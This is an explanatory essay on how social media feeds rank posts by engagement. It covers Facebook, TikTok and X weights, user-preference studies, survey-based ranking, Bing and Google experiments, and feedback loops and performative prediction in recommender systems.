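Penalties didn't reliably keep harmful posts from the top of the feed. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software judged harmful, which was usually enough to push it far down the feed. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion points, so they stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the multiplier for live video could make it count for up to 600 times as much as other posts. Facebook lowered that limit to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

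When Facebook finally set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. The company had spent years weighing such changes against engagement, but users were as active after this one as before. A spokesperson, Dani Lever, told the Post that Facebook was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so that it could show such content to fewer people.

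The angry emoji became the best-known part of the story, but it was probably a small part of the formula. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that "love" carried the same weight and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Post's headline for the same reason and suggested one about new emojis with unintended consequences. The correction is fair, but the finding still holds, because a rare reaction can lift the particular posts that attract it, and removing the weight did change what people saw. In the example above, setting the angry reaction to zero lowers the insulting post from 220 points to 170, but it still ranks above the baby post because most of its points come from comments.

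### What the leaked documents can prove

Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave the documents to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The documents are strong evidence of Facebook's weights, what its researchers told managers, and which proposals the managers turned down. Facebook publicly disputed the conclusions that journalists drew from them. The documents are weaker evidence of anyone's motives. Zuckerberg's remark about tradeoffs, for instance, comes from a colleague's notes, which do not record how large a loss of MSI he would have accepted.

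They are weaker still on cause and effect. A memo's claim that the 2018 change made politics angrier may rest on interviews, a survey or a controlled test, and outsiders can't rerun any of them. The most convincing findings to have come out are those in which Facebook changed a weight and observed a difference, as it did with downstream MSI and the angry reaction. Those results cover what the feed contained, but not whether anyone who read it became angrier or changed their mind, which only experiments on users can measure.

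The files are also a selective record. Cameron and colleagues, who helped to publish them, call the view fragmented, and they withheld two parts of a five-part series on the MSI metric because of sensitive information. Memos that warn of harm are also more likely to leak than routine ones. Facebook's spokesperson Andy Stone answered that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the researchers had made a narrower claim, that the change rewarded people for making disputes worse.

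### The same formula at TikTok and X

TikTok uses a formula of the same form. An employee who was disturbed by videos that could encourage self-harm gave the New York Times an internal document, and the company confirmed that it was authentic. As *What Makes TikTok Tick* reports, it contains this equation:

score = *P*like × *V*like + *P*comment × *V*comment + *E*playtime × *V*playtime + *P*play × *V*play

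The Times did not define the terms, but *P* most likely stands for a probability, *E* for an expected amount and *V* for the value that TikTok gives to each. The real equation is much more complicated but follows the same logic, according to a passage that We Got This Covered quotes from the document. According to the document, the company's ultimate goal is more daily users, and it optimizes two measures to get them, time spent and retention (whether a person comes back). Internal messages that Michigan Public (2024) reported are consistent with this. A project manager working on a tool to limit screen time wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent".

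Without the values of *V*, outsiders can't tell what kind of feed the equation produces. A large value for playtime would make the feed resemble YouTube's in 2012, and a large value for comments would make it resemble Facebook's in 2018.

X first published its engagement weights in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that no major platform had done this before. The weights were not in the code itself because engineers adjust them too often, and the company changed the file within days. CSMaP's early *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* puts a reply at 27 times a retweet, while the later *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives 13.5. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, which linked ranking to revenue more directly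 than any weight on replies.

In August 2026 X published the weights again, in a release 10 to 15 times larger than its earlier code, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X has updated the weights several times since. The table compares the weights from 2023, August 2026 and early December. The negative 2023 weights come from PostEverywhere's list, and the August weights come from Social Media Today. The December weights come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an outside user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. A dash means these sources give no separate figure.

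| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | – | – |
| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Sharing by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (with mute and block) | −43 | −55.72 |
| Mute | – | −59 | −58.8 |
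| Block | – | −31 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The weights multiply the chance that a given viewer will act, not the number of people who have already liked or reported the post. One report therefore does not cancel 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), a popular claim that JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rebuts in a detailed reading of the August code. Rare actions need large weights to influence the score. If a viewer has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.5 percent chance of replying, each adds 0.025 to the score, while a one in ten thousand chance of reporting it subtracts 0.023. Comparisons across the years are only rough, because the models that produce the probabilities have also changed. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research makes a related point in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, arguing that the code is less transparent than it looks because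 a transformer now controls the selection.

Replies have caused X the same trouble that comments caused Facebook. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes research on 715 American users who installed a browser extension in the autumn of 2024. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of their interactions, but people often replied to posts that went against their values, and replies seemed to influence the feed more than likes did. People who argued with a post got more posts like it. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other explanations, but X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely confirmed the mechanism. Bier wrote that the model that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger), and that the company had known that angry replies brought people more of it.

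X tried to fix this in July 2026 by favouring conversation between people who know each other, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. Bier described a fifteenfold boost for friends' posts, but according to JOPR, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. A stranger's provocation with a 4 percent chance of a reply then gets 0.20 from the reply term, and a friend's post with a 2 percent chance gets 0.40. Before the change, the friend's post would have got 0.10, less than the stranger's. Bier claimed that the change reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data.

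With the December release, X also uses an AI system to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, predicted replies to a post with the reply label do not count towards its score. Mick found the labels in the public code but could not confirm that they affect the ranking yet, because a switch is missing from the code. X has also built, but not turned on, a rule that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70 percent if they get unusually many reposts relative to their likes, a pattern X calls "negativity". Each of these measures addresses a case in which a weight on activity rewarded the wrong post, and people who write posts for a living will look for other such cases.

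Meanwhile, viewing time is coming back as a ranking signal. In 2023 Narayanan found no sign that Twitter was predicting how long people would pause over a post, and approved, because people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share. By August 2026 each predicted second added 0.004 points to a post's score, so at face value ten seconds counted for more than a 5 percent chance of a like. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Elon Musk said that X was building models to better predict viewing time and whether people would finish reading a post. A post that people read to the end may deserve a higher place than one that provokes angry replies, but viewing time doesn't measure whether they were glad to have read it.

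## The gap between what people click on and what they say they want

A system can predict every click and every minute of viewing and still serve people badly, because people often do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host correctly predicts that the guest would eat a second bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will put the chips somewhere else.

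### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability *p*, the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. For each item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.

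The expected number of items in a session is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and the expected net value to the reflective self is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items the user watched after having had enough, which lengthen the session without benefiting the user. If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

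Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, so the user wants ten videos on average. With no impulsive viewing (*p* = 0), the user watches ten and gains 5. If the platform switches to more compulsive videos and *p* rises to 0.8, the session grows to 14 videos and the gain falls to 1. Engagement keeps climbing with *p* until the session reaches its maximum of 15 videos, where the gain is zero. If *p* rises any further, the user quits and engagement collapses.

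The platform could also have reached 14 videos by finding content that held the user's real interest for longer. The gain would then have been 7 instead of 1, but the session length would have been the same. An A/B test that measures only session length can't distinguish the two cases.

Compulsive content is not always bad in this model, because a more gripping video may also be better. If *v* rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to *p*, the user's gain rises from 5 to 6 as *p* increases to 0.5. Beyond that point the gain falls, while sessions keep growing to almost 19 videos. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only up to that point, which can't be identified from session lengths.

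These results depend on several assumptions. The platform's only goal in the model is to make users happy, so the problem arises even without advertising revenue. All items come from the same pool, and the feed doesn't adapt during a session. The reflective self correctly estimates the value of a visit. Someone who underestimates the pull of the feed would keep returning even when visits leave them worse off, so the model may be too optimistic here.

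The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is disputable. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a person can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it.

Finally, past viewing doesn't change the user's tastes here, whereas in a model of addiction it would. The platform gains by getting people to act against their wishes without changing those wishes. This still counts as shaping under the first section's definition, because the influence is against the person's interest and the target rewards it.

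### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared behaviour with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions and their own and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They also judged whether political tweets were hostile to the other side.

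Milli and colleagues give the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies was 0.24 higher. The ranked tweets made readers angrier (0.27) but also slightly happier (0.12), and worsened their opinion of the other side (−0.17).

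Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For politics, at least, the ranking seems to have been better at finding tweets that held people's attention than tweets they wanted.

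The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

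The small pool of tweets may partly explain that side effect. About half had come from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not become more one-sided. The audit was also limited to immediate reactions to one snapshot of the feed, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

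### People who use an app and wish it did not exist

A person can also wish an app didn't exist and still use it, without any failure of self-control. If most students on a campus use Instagram, someone who stays off it misses news and invitations. As more people join, staying off gets worse, until joining is the better option even for someone who was happiest when nobody had it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap.

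Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested the idea on more than 1,000 American college students in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). Each student named the payment they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later offer some students a randomly chosen payment, but only if their answers implied that they would accept it, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. Students also put a price on having all participants at their university, themselves included, deactivate together. The table shows the paper's results.

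| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users want to deactivate alone | $55 | $47 |
| The same, if the other participants also get an offer to deactivate | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to deactivate | $24 | $6 |
| Users who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who would pay for everyone to deactivate | 83% | 56% |
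| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

The first row appears to show that users benefit, and a company that judges by behaviour would read it that way. The third row has the opposite sign because it compares using the app with a campus where nobody does. Among users who wanted a world without the app, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok. A general dislike of phones does not seem to explain the result, since only 5 percent of students wanted a world without map apps.

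The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average is only $6 and fewer than half of users gave a negative value. The last row also fits poorly with the row on negative values. On TikTok, far more users put a negative value on the platform than said they would prefer a world without it, while on Instagram fewer did. The two measures correlate across individuals, but the share of people in the trap depends on the question. Students also had to imagine a mass deactivation that might never happen. According to Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 working paper, it would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students joined, and participants put the chance of it going ahead at about 45 percent for Instagram.

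In such a market, a company can gain by making life worse for people who don't use its product. The working paper's example is the green bubbles that mark texts from people without an iPhone. An app that keeps reminding people what their friends are doing could have the same effect, and an engagement metric would count the resulting use as demand.

### Why platforms still rely on behaviour

People do choose these products, and about 90 percent of the students who used TikTok or Instagram valued their own access as long as others kept theirs. Engagement ranking also brings people back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent much less time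 on the platform and returned less often.

Stated preferences are also much scarcer than clicks. Platforms can ask people about only a tiny fraction of what they see, so they train models to predict the missing answers. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4 percent of the variation.

Asking users "Do you like this post?" can produce quite different results from asking "Is this post good for the world?" On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5. A company can also pick a question because of the answers it tends to get. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

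Fans also bias ratings. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, report that loyal viewers tend to give their favourite stars high ratings. Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its five latest videos. People who have chosen to watch an extreme video are poor judges of whether YouTube should show it to anyone else. Opponents can also distort ratings by organising to mark a video down.

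### Ranking by survey answers

Even sparse surveys can help a company work out what its engagement numbers mean. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people about a session as soon as it ends. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop watching. Another test is to suggest breaks. If many people leave at the first one, they had probably already had enough.

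YouTube has built survey answers into its ranking. In 2019 Bergen and Shaw reported that the company had a new internal metric called "quality watch time", meant to reward videos that did more than keep people on their phones. YouTube had not decided how to calculate it, but the company's new metrics already influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators.

Two years later YouTube described a measure with a similar aim, "valued watchtime". Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts. A model predicts ratings for viewers who didn't give one, and engineers check it against real ratings kept out of its training. If a viewer spends 40 minutes on a two-star video and 15 on a five-star one, ordinary watch time is 55 minutes and valued watch time is 15. YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the algorithm's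 two goals, alongside helping viewers find videos they want to watch. It has not said how much ordinary watch time it would give up to improve satisfaction.

*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asked randomly chosen viewers of short videos how well a video matched their interests. Meta's older rules guessed interests from behaviour, and viewers confirmed only 48.3 percent of the matches those rules identified. A model trained on the viewers' answers raised that to 63.2 percent, and Meta added the model's predictions to its ranking formula.

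In Meta's A/B tests on more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.84 percent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 percent and more people came back, so Meta didn't lose engagement by asking people. But the test doesn't show what Meta would do if raising survey ratings meant lowering engagement, and a video can match someone's interests perfectly even when they would rather be asleep.

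Some companies infer what they call "satisfaction" from users' behaviour. *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a video search system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Its satisfaction score is zero if the user follows up with a similar query, which is a sensible sign that the first results were poor. Otherwise, the score is higher the sooner the user searches again, and higher still if the user returns the next day. Quick returns are much weaker evidence of satisfaction, because a compulsive user can score as well as a contented one.

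### Quality signals and the time they take to pay off

A quality signal is a score for the item itself, regardless of who is viewing it, such as a rating for clickbait or for reliable information. It can correct for viewers who enjoy falsehoods. YouTube says some people report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but it doesn't want to recommend those videos. It pays people to rate videos against published guidelines, then trains a model on their ratings to assess the rest of the site's videos.

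Using such signals often lowers engagement at first and raises it later. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks. YouTube says it was up 0.5 percent after two and a half months. Facebook tested the reverse by removing many quality signals, including those against clickbait, from some users' feeds. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

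Companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short would have favoured the tabloid videos, the clickbait and Facebook's extra notifications.

Quality scores and surveys can also be combined. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted people would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. But quality scores replace the viewer's judgment with that of the company and its raters, which is easier to defend for a medical claim than for a tabloid story that someone enjoys.

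### Ranking for approval across political divides

A company can avoid relying on its own judgment by promoting posts that people on opposing sides both approve of, which is known as bridging. In 2020 Facebook found that comments that drew a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than comments that drew people from only one side. Twitter used a similar rule to choose which user-written corrections to show.

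*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. One version replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable and engaging. Other versions moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, moved toxic ones down, added news, or showed political figures defying stereotypes.

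Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the effect equals about two and a half years of growth. The effect on the study's full index of hostility between parties was still small, at 0.03 standard deviations. The ranking that raised constructive posts while lowering toxic ones had a statistically significant effect on its own, as did the one that added news. The other three, including the ranking by predicted approval from both parties, did not have statistically significant effects on their own.

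Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, even though their feeds were less hostile. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and it couldn't change what other people posted. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger if a platform adopts such a ranking, because writers would adapt to it. Publishers' response to Facebook's 2018 weights makes this plausible, but no platform-wide test has confirmed it.

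### A feed without profiling

The European Union has left the choice to users. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Platforms can choose what to use instead, such as showing the newest posts from accounts the person follows or showing everyone the same popular items. In its early days, YouTube showed everyone the same page of trending videos and found that few people watched them.

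Platforms have a commercial reason not to promote such an option, since time on Facebook fell by 20 percent when researchers gave people a mostly chronological feed in 2020. Few people look for one either, and between 1 and 10 percent of Twitter's users had opted out of the ranked feed by 2022, according to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite. That is weak evidence that the rest were content with it, because most people keep the default setting. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 percent did so, but 35 percent left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

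## Training on behaviour the system has itself caused

Because most people keep the default feed, much of what a platform records about them is how they respond to what it chose to show them. Training the next model on that record can change what people see, and perhaps what they like, even if the model only makes predictions.

In this feedback loop, a person can respond only to the few items the system picks, so the log doesn't record how they would have responded to the rest. Engineers treat the responses as evidence of preference and use them to train the model that picks the items for the next log. As with search ads, training rewards only accurate predictions of a given log, so it doesn't reward the model for making people keener to click or easier to predict.

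### One user, two topics

Suppose a user clicks on 52 percent of football videos and 48 percent of cooking videos. The platform starts by showing 100 of each and logs 52 clicks on football and 48 on cooking. From then on it shows 100 videos a day, all on the topic with more clicks.

If the user's tastes never change, each day adds 52 football clicks and no cooking clicks. Football makes up 68 percent of the logged clicks after one day (104 of 152) and 92 percent after ten days (572 of 620). A model that uses the share of clicks to measure interest would now classify the user as a devoted football fan, although they would still click on cooking almost as often as football if it were shown.

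A better model would divide clicks by showings. Its estimates would stay at 52 percent for football and 48 percent for cooking, but the feed would still contain no cooking, so the model could never correct an early mistake. If the true rate for cooking was 55 percent but the first 100 cooking videos happened to get only 48 clicks, the platform would keep showing football.

Now suppose that each day of football also adds one percentage point to the user's chance of clicking on a football video. After ten days that chance is 62 percent, while the chance for cooking is still 48. Football's share of the logged clicks is 93 percent (617 of 665), almost the same as when tastes were fixed. The click rate per showing rises this time, but the start of the season or a model that has got better at picking football videos could also raise it.

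*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) defines a filter bubble as a narrowing of what the system shows, and an echo chamber as a change in the user's interest caused by repeated exposure. If the user in the example has fixed tastes, they are in a filter bubble only. To test for an echo chamber too, the platform would have to give a mixed feed to some similar users chosen at random, then show everyone the same videos and compare their clicks.

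### Why the logs at Bing misled

Engineers who build ad placement systems have the same trouble interpreting their logs. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) examines the ad system of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The system's predicted click rates help determine which ads appear, so they affect users' clicks and willingness to return, advertisers' later bids, and the data used to train the next model.

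The study tested whether a popular ad at the top of the results raises or lowers clicks on the ad just below it. It compared 2,000 pages on which the top ad had a predicted click rate below 15 percent with 2,000 on which the predicted rate was higher. The table gives the share of pages in each group on which users clicked the second ad.

| Top ad's predicted click rate | All pages | Pages where the second ad had a low predicted rate | Pages where the second ad had a high predicted rate |
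|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, a popular top ad seems to help the second ad, but within each of the other two columns it seems to hurt it. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It probably arises here because users wanted different things. Someone who searches for car insurance is more likely to click on any ad than someone who searches for a principle of logic, so the pages with popular top ads include more shoppers. Splitting the pages removes some of this difference, but unrecorded causes could reverse the result again.

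A model that took the top ad into account would probably predict clicks more accurately. It would also give lower scores to second ads on commercial pages, and more of those ads would miss the minimum score for a prominent position. Bottou and colleagues expected that Bing would then lose clicks and money despite the better model. The data didn't show how much it would lose, so even a correct reading of the log would not have been enough for Bing to decide what to do.

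They solved the problem by adding chance to the system. On each page view, Bing multiplied the minimum score for prominent ads by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95 percent of cases. The number could not depend on what the user wanted, so any link between it and the clicks had to be an effect of the minimum score. After collecting 22 million pages in five weeks, the researchers could estimate the average number of clicks per page under settings that Bing had not used:

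*Y*\* ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *y*ᵢ × *P*\*(*m*ᵢ) / *P*(*m*ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is the number of clicks on page *i* and *m*ᵢ is the random multiplier on that page. *P* gives the likelihood of that multiplier in the experiment, and *P*\* gives its likelihood under the new setting. If a multiplier would come up twice as often under the new setting, the clicks on that page count twice.

To check the method, Bing lowered the minimum score by about 18 percent on a separate slice of traffic, and the results closely matched the estimates. The random numbers slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The estimates became much less certain outside the range the random numbers covered.

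A video platform could do something similar by showing cooking videos a random 10% of the time. If tastes stayed fixed, it would get 51.6 clicks per 100 videos instead of 52, and its estimate for cooking would stay up to date.

Bing assigned page views at random, regardless of who was searching, so the experiment measured only immediate responses. Bottou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates describe what would have happened if users and advertisers had not reacted to the change. They also warn that too many irrelevant ads can train users to ignore ads altogether. To measure such a slow effect, a company has to treat the same people in the same way for months.

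### How Google measured a change in its users

Google's search-ads group ran such experiments. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call a fall in people's general willingness to click on ads "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness". An ordinary A/B test can't isolate either. If people who get extra ads click on a smaller share of them after three months, they may have learned to ignore ads, or the extra ads may be worse. The change in willingness is also small, so a holiday season or another change to the system can easily hide it.

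To address this, the researchers ended the test by showing everyone identical pages. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had seen in the preceding months. To get results while the test was still running, they also compared people who had seen the new version throughout with randomly chosen people who saw it only on the day of the comparison. Both groups saw the same pages that day and differed only in what they had seen before.

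In ten experiments that changed the number or ranking of ads, people's willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), seeing or clicking on good ads made people more willing to click on later ones, and poor ads made them less willing. Ad quality included the quality of the pages the ads led to.

Google identified people by the cookies in their browsers, and some asked whether the effect came from a peculiarity of cookies that survive for months. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they see no reason for such a peculiarity to be related to ad quality. Their measurements are averages over large groups, and they show a change in a habit of attention, which is smaller than a change in taste or belief. Still, this is strong evidence that a deployed system changed its users, because the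 difference between the groups persisted when everyone saw the same pages.

In response to the findings, Google changed its auction in 2011 to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking on an ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Each long study took about three months, so the group built a model that predicts a change's long-term effect from short-term measurements, and used it to judge new experiments.

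After that last step, Google's measure of success included people's future willingness to click, so a version of the ad system could score better by changing its users. In this case, the way to change them was to show better ads, so the incentive worked in the users' favour.

### Simulations of narrowing tastes

Much of the research on whether feedback loops change tastes relies on simulations, in which researchers decide how people respond. In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind, a user sees five items at a time. Clicking an item shifts the user's interest in it by a small amount, and seeing it without clicking shifts that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. The size and direction of the shift vary by item.

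The researchers compared five recommenders in a simulation. Four of them soon showed little except the five items that clicks reinforced most strongly, and the user's strongest interests narrowed to the same five. The fifth picked items at random and changed the user's interests much more slowly. The recommender that predicted best, because it knew the user's interests exactly, narrowed them faster than those that had to learn from clicks.

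Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, three of them at Facebook, studied a more realistic recommender that learns about similar items together. It gives each item *x* a score *s*, which is positive if the user is more likely than not to respond well, and then picks what to show with probability

*f*(*x*) = exp(*βs*ₓ) / Σ exp(*βs*)

where the sum runs over all items. The parameter *β* controls randomness. When *β* is close to zero, every item has about the same chance, and as *β* grows, the system comes closer to always showing the top item. For the user who likes football and cooking 52 to 48, the system picks football 52 percent of the time if *β* is 0.5 and 58 percent if *β* is 2. If the user's tastes move to 80 and 20, the figures become 80 percent and 99.6 percent.

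Kalimeris and colleagues assume that users drift slightly towards items with positive scores and away from those with negative ones. They prove that the system then has only one resting point, a user with no preferences at all, and that this point is unstable, so any initial leaning, even 52 to 48, keeps growing. In simulations with artificial items and with real ratings of films and songs, a higher *β* made the recommendations narrow faster. It also sped up the drift in users' tastes with the real ratings, but slowed it with the artificial items.

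Even when problematic items made up only 0.1 percent of the pool, the system showed them more and more often to users who leaned towards them. Recommendations of milder, similar items led to the problematic ones.

The researchers also tested a remedy on real Facebook users for whom borderline nudity, which Facebook says its rules allow, had made up more than 25 percent of recommended videos for a week. For about 37,000 of them, the company multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and it left the scores unchanged for a similar group. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent. The feed had evidently been showing these people so many borderline videos that even engagement suffered. The test did not measure whether anyone's tastes had changed, and the same result could have occurred without any change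 if the system had given too much weight to earlier clicks.

Both papers assume the drift. Someone who gets bored after fifty football videos would behave differently, and only experiments on real users can show which reaction is more common. Results also vary with the recommender. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop that regularly retrains its recommender on new purchases. Most of the recommenders tested concentrated purchases on fewer products, but only some made shoppers more alike.

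### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The general theory of such loops, called performative prediction, has roots in economics. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasts were impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and change the outcome. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that a forecast can allow for the reaction and still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the reaction can either make a prediction false or help it come true. Drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it, while viewers often click on a video because a platform predicted they would and put it at the top.

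Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), also in a paper called *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Let *D*(*θ*) be the data that result when a platform uses the model *θ*, and let *ℓ* be the prediction error. A model *θ*ₛ is performatively stable if

*θ*ₛ = the *θ* that minimises the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over data *z* from *D*(*θ*ₛ)

In other words, if engineers retrain the model on the data it has produced, they get the same model back.

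Perdomo and colleagues give an example about a biased coin that also fits the football fan. The model forecasts a click on a football video with probability 0.5 + *θ*. The user's actual probability is 0.5 + 0.02 + 0.4*θ*, where 0.4 is an invented figure for how strongly the forecast influences the user. For cooking videos, the terms after 0.5 are subtracted in both formulas. Before the model has any influence, the user clicks on 52 percent of football videos, so the first forecast is 52 percent. Once the platform uses that forecast, the user clicks on 52.8 percent. Retraining raises the forecast to 52.8 percent, and the user then clicks on 53.1 percent. With further retraining, *θ* settles at 0.02 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.033, where the forecast and the user's actual click rate are both about 53.3 percent.

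At a stable point, every new log matches the model's predictions, even though the user would have clicked less without the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore call echo chambers an apt metaphor for such points.

They also distinguish learning, which predicts well by fitting the data as they are, from steering, which does so by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In this example, a forecast of 60 percent has the smallest error once its own influence is counted. The user would then click on 56 percent of football videos, so the forecast would be four points too high. Its average squared error would still be slightly lower than at the stable point (0.2480 against 0.2489), because behaviour further from fifty-fifty is easier to predict. Ordinary retraining takes each log as fixed, so it doesn't optimise for this gain, but a system that plans several steps ahead might.

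Retraining does not always reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if a change in the model has a small enough effect on the data and the error measure has a suitable shape. In the example, the distance to the stable point shrinks by 60 percent each round. According to Kalimeris and colleagues, many real recommender systems, including the type they studied, don't meet the theorem's conditions.

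Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. Suppose a video's own quality accounts for *s* seconds of viewing, and its prominence adds *b* seconds for each second the platform forecasts. Engineers can also add a penalty *δ* that pulls forecasts towards zero. If the current forecast is *f*, the next one is

(*s* + *bf*) / (1 + *δ*)

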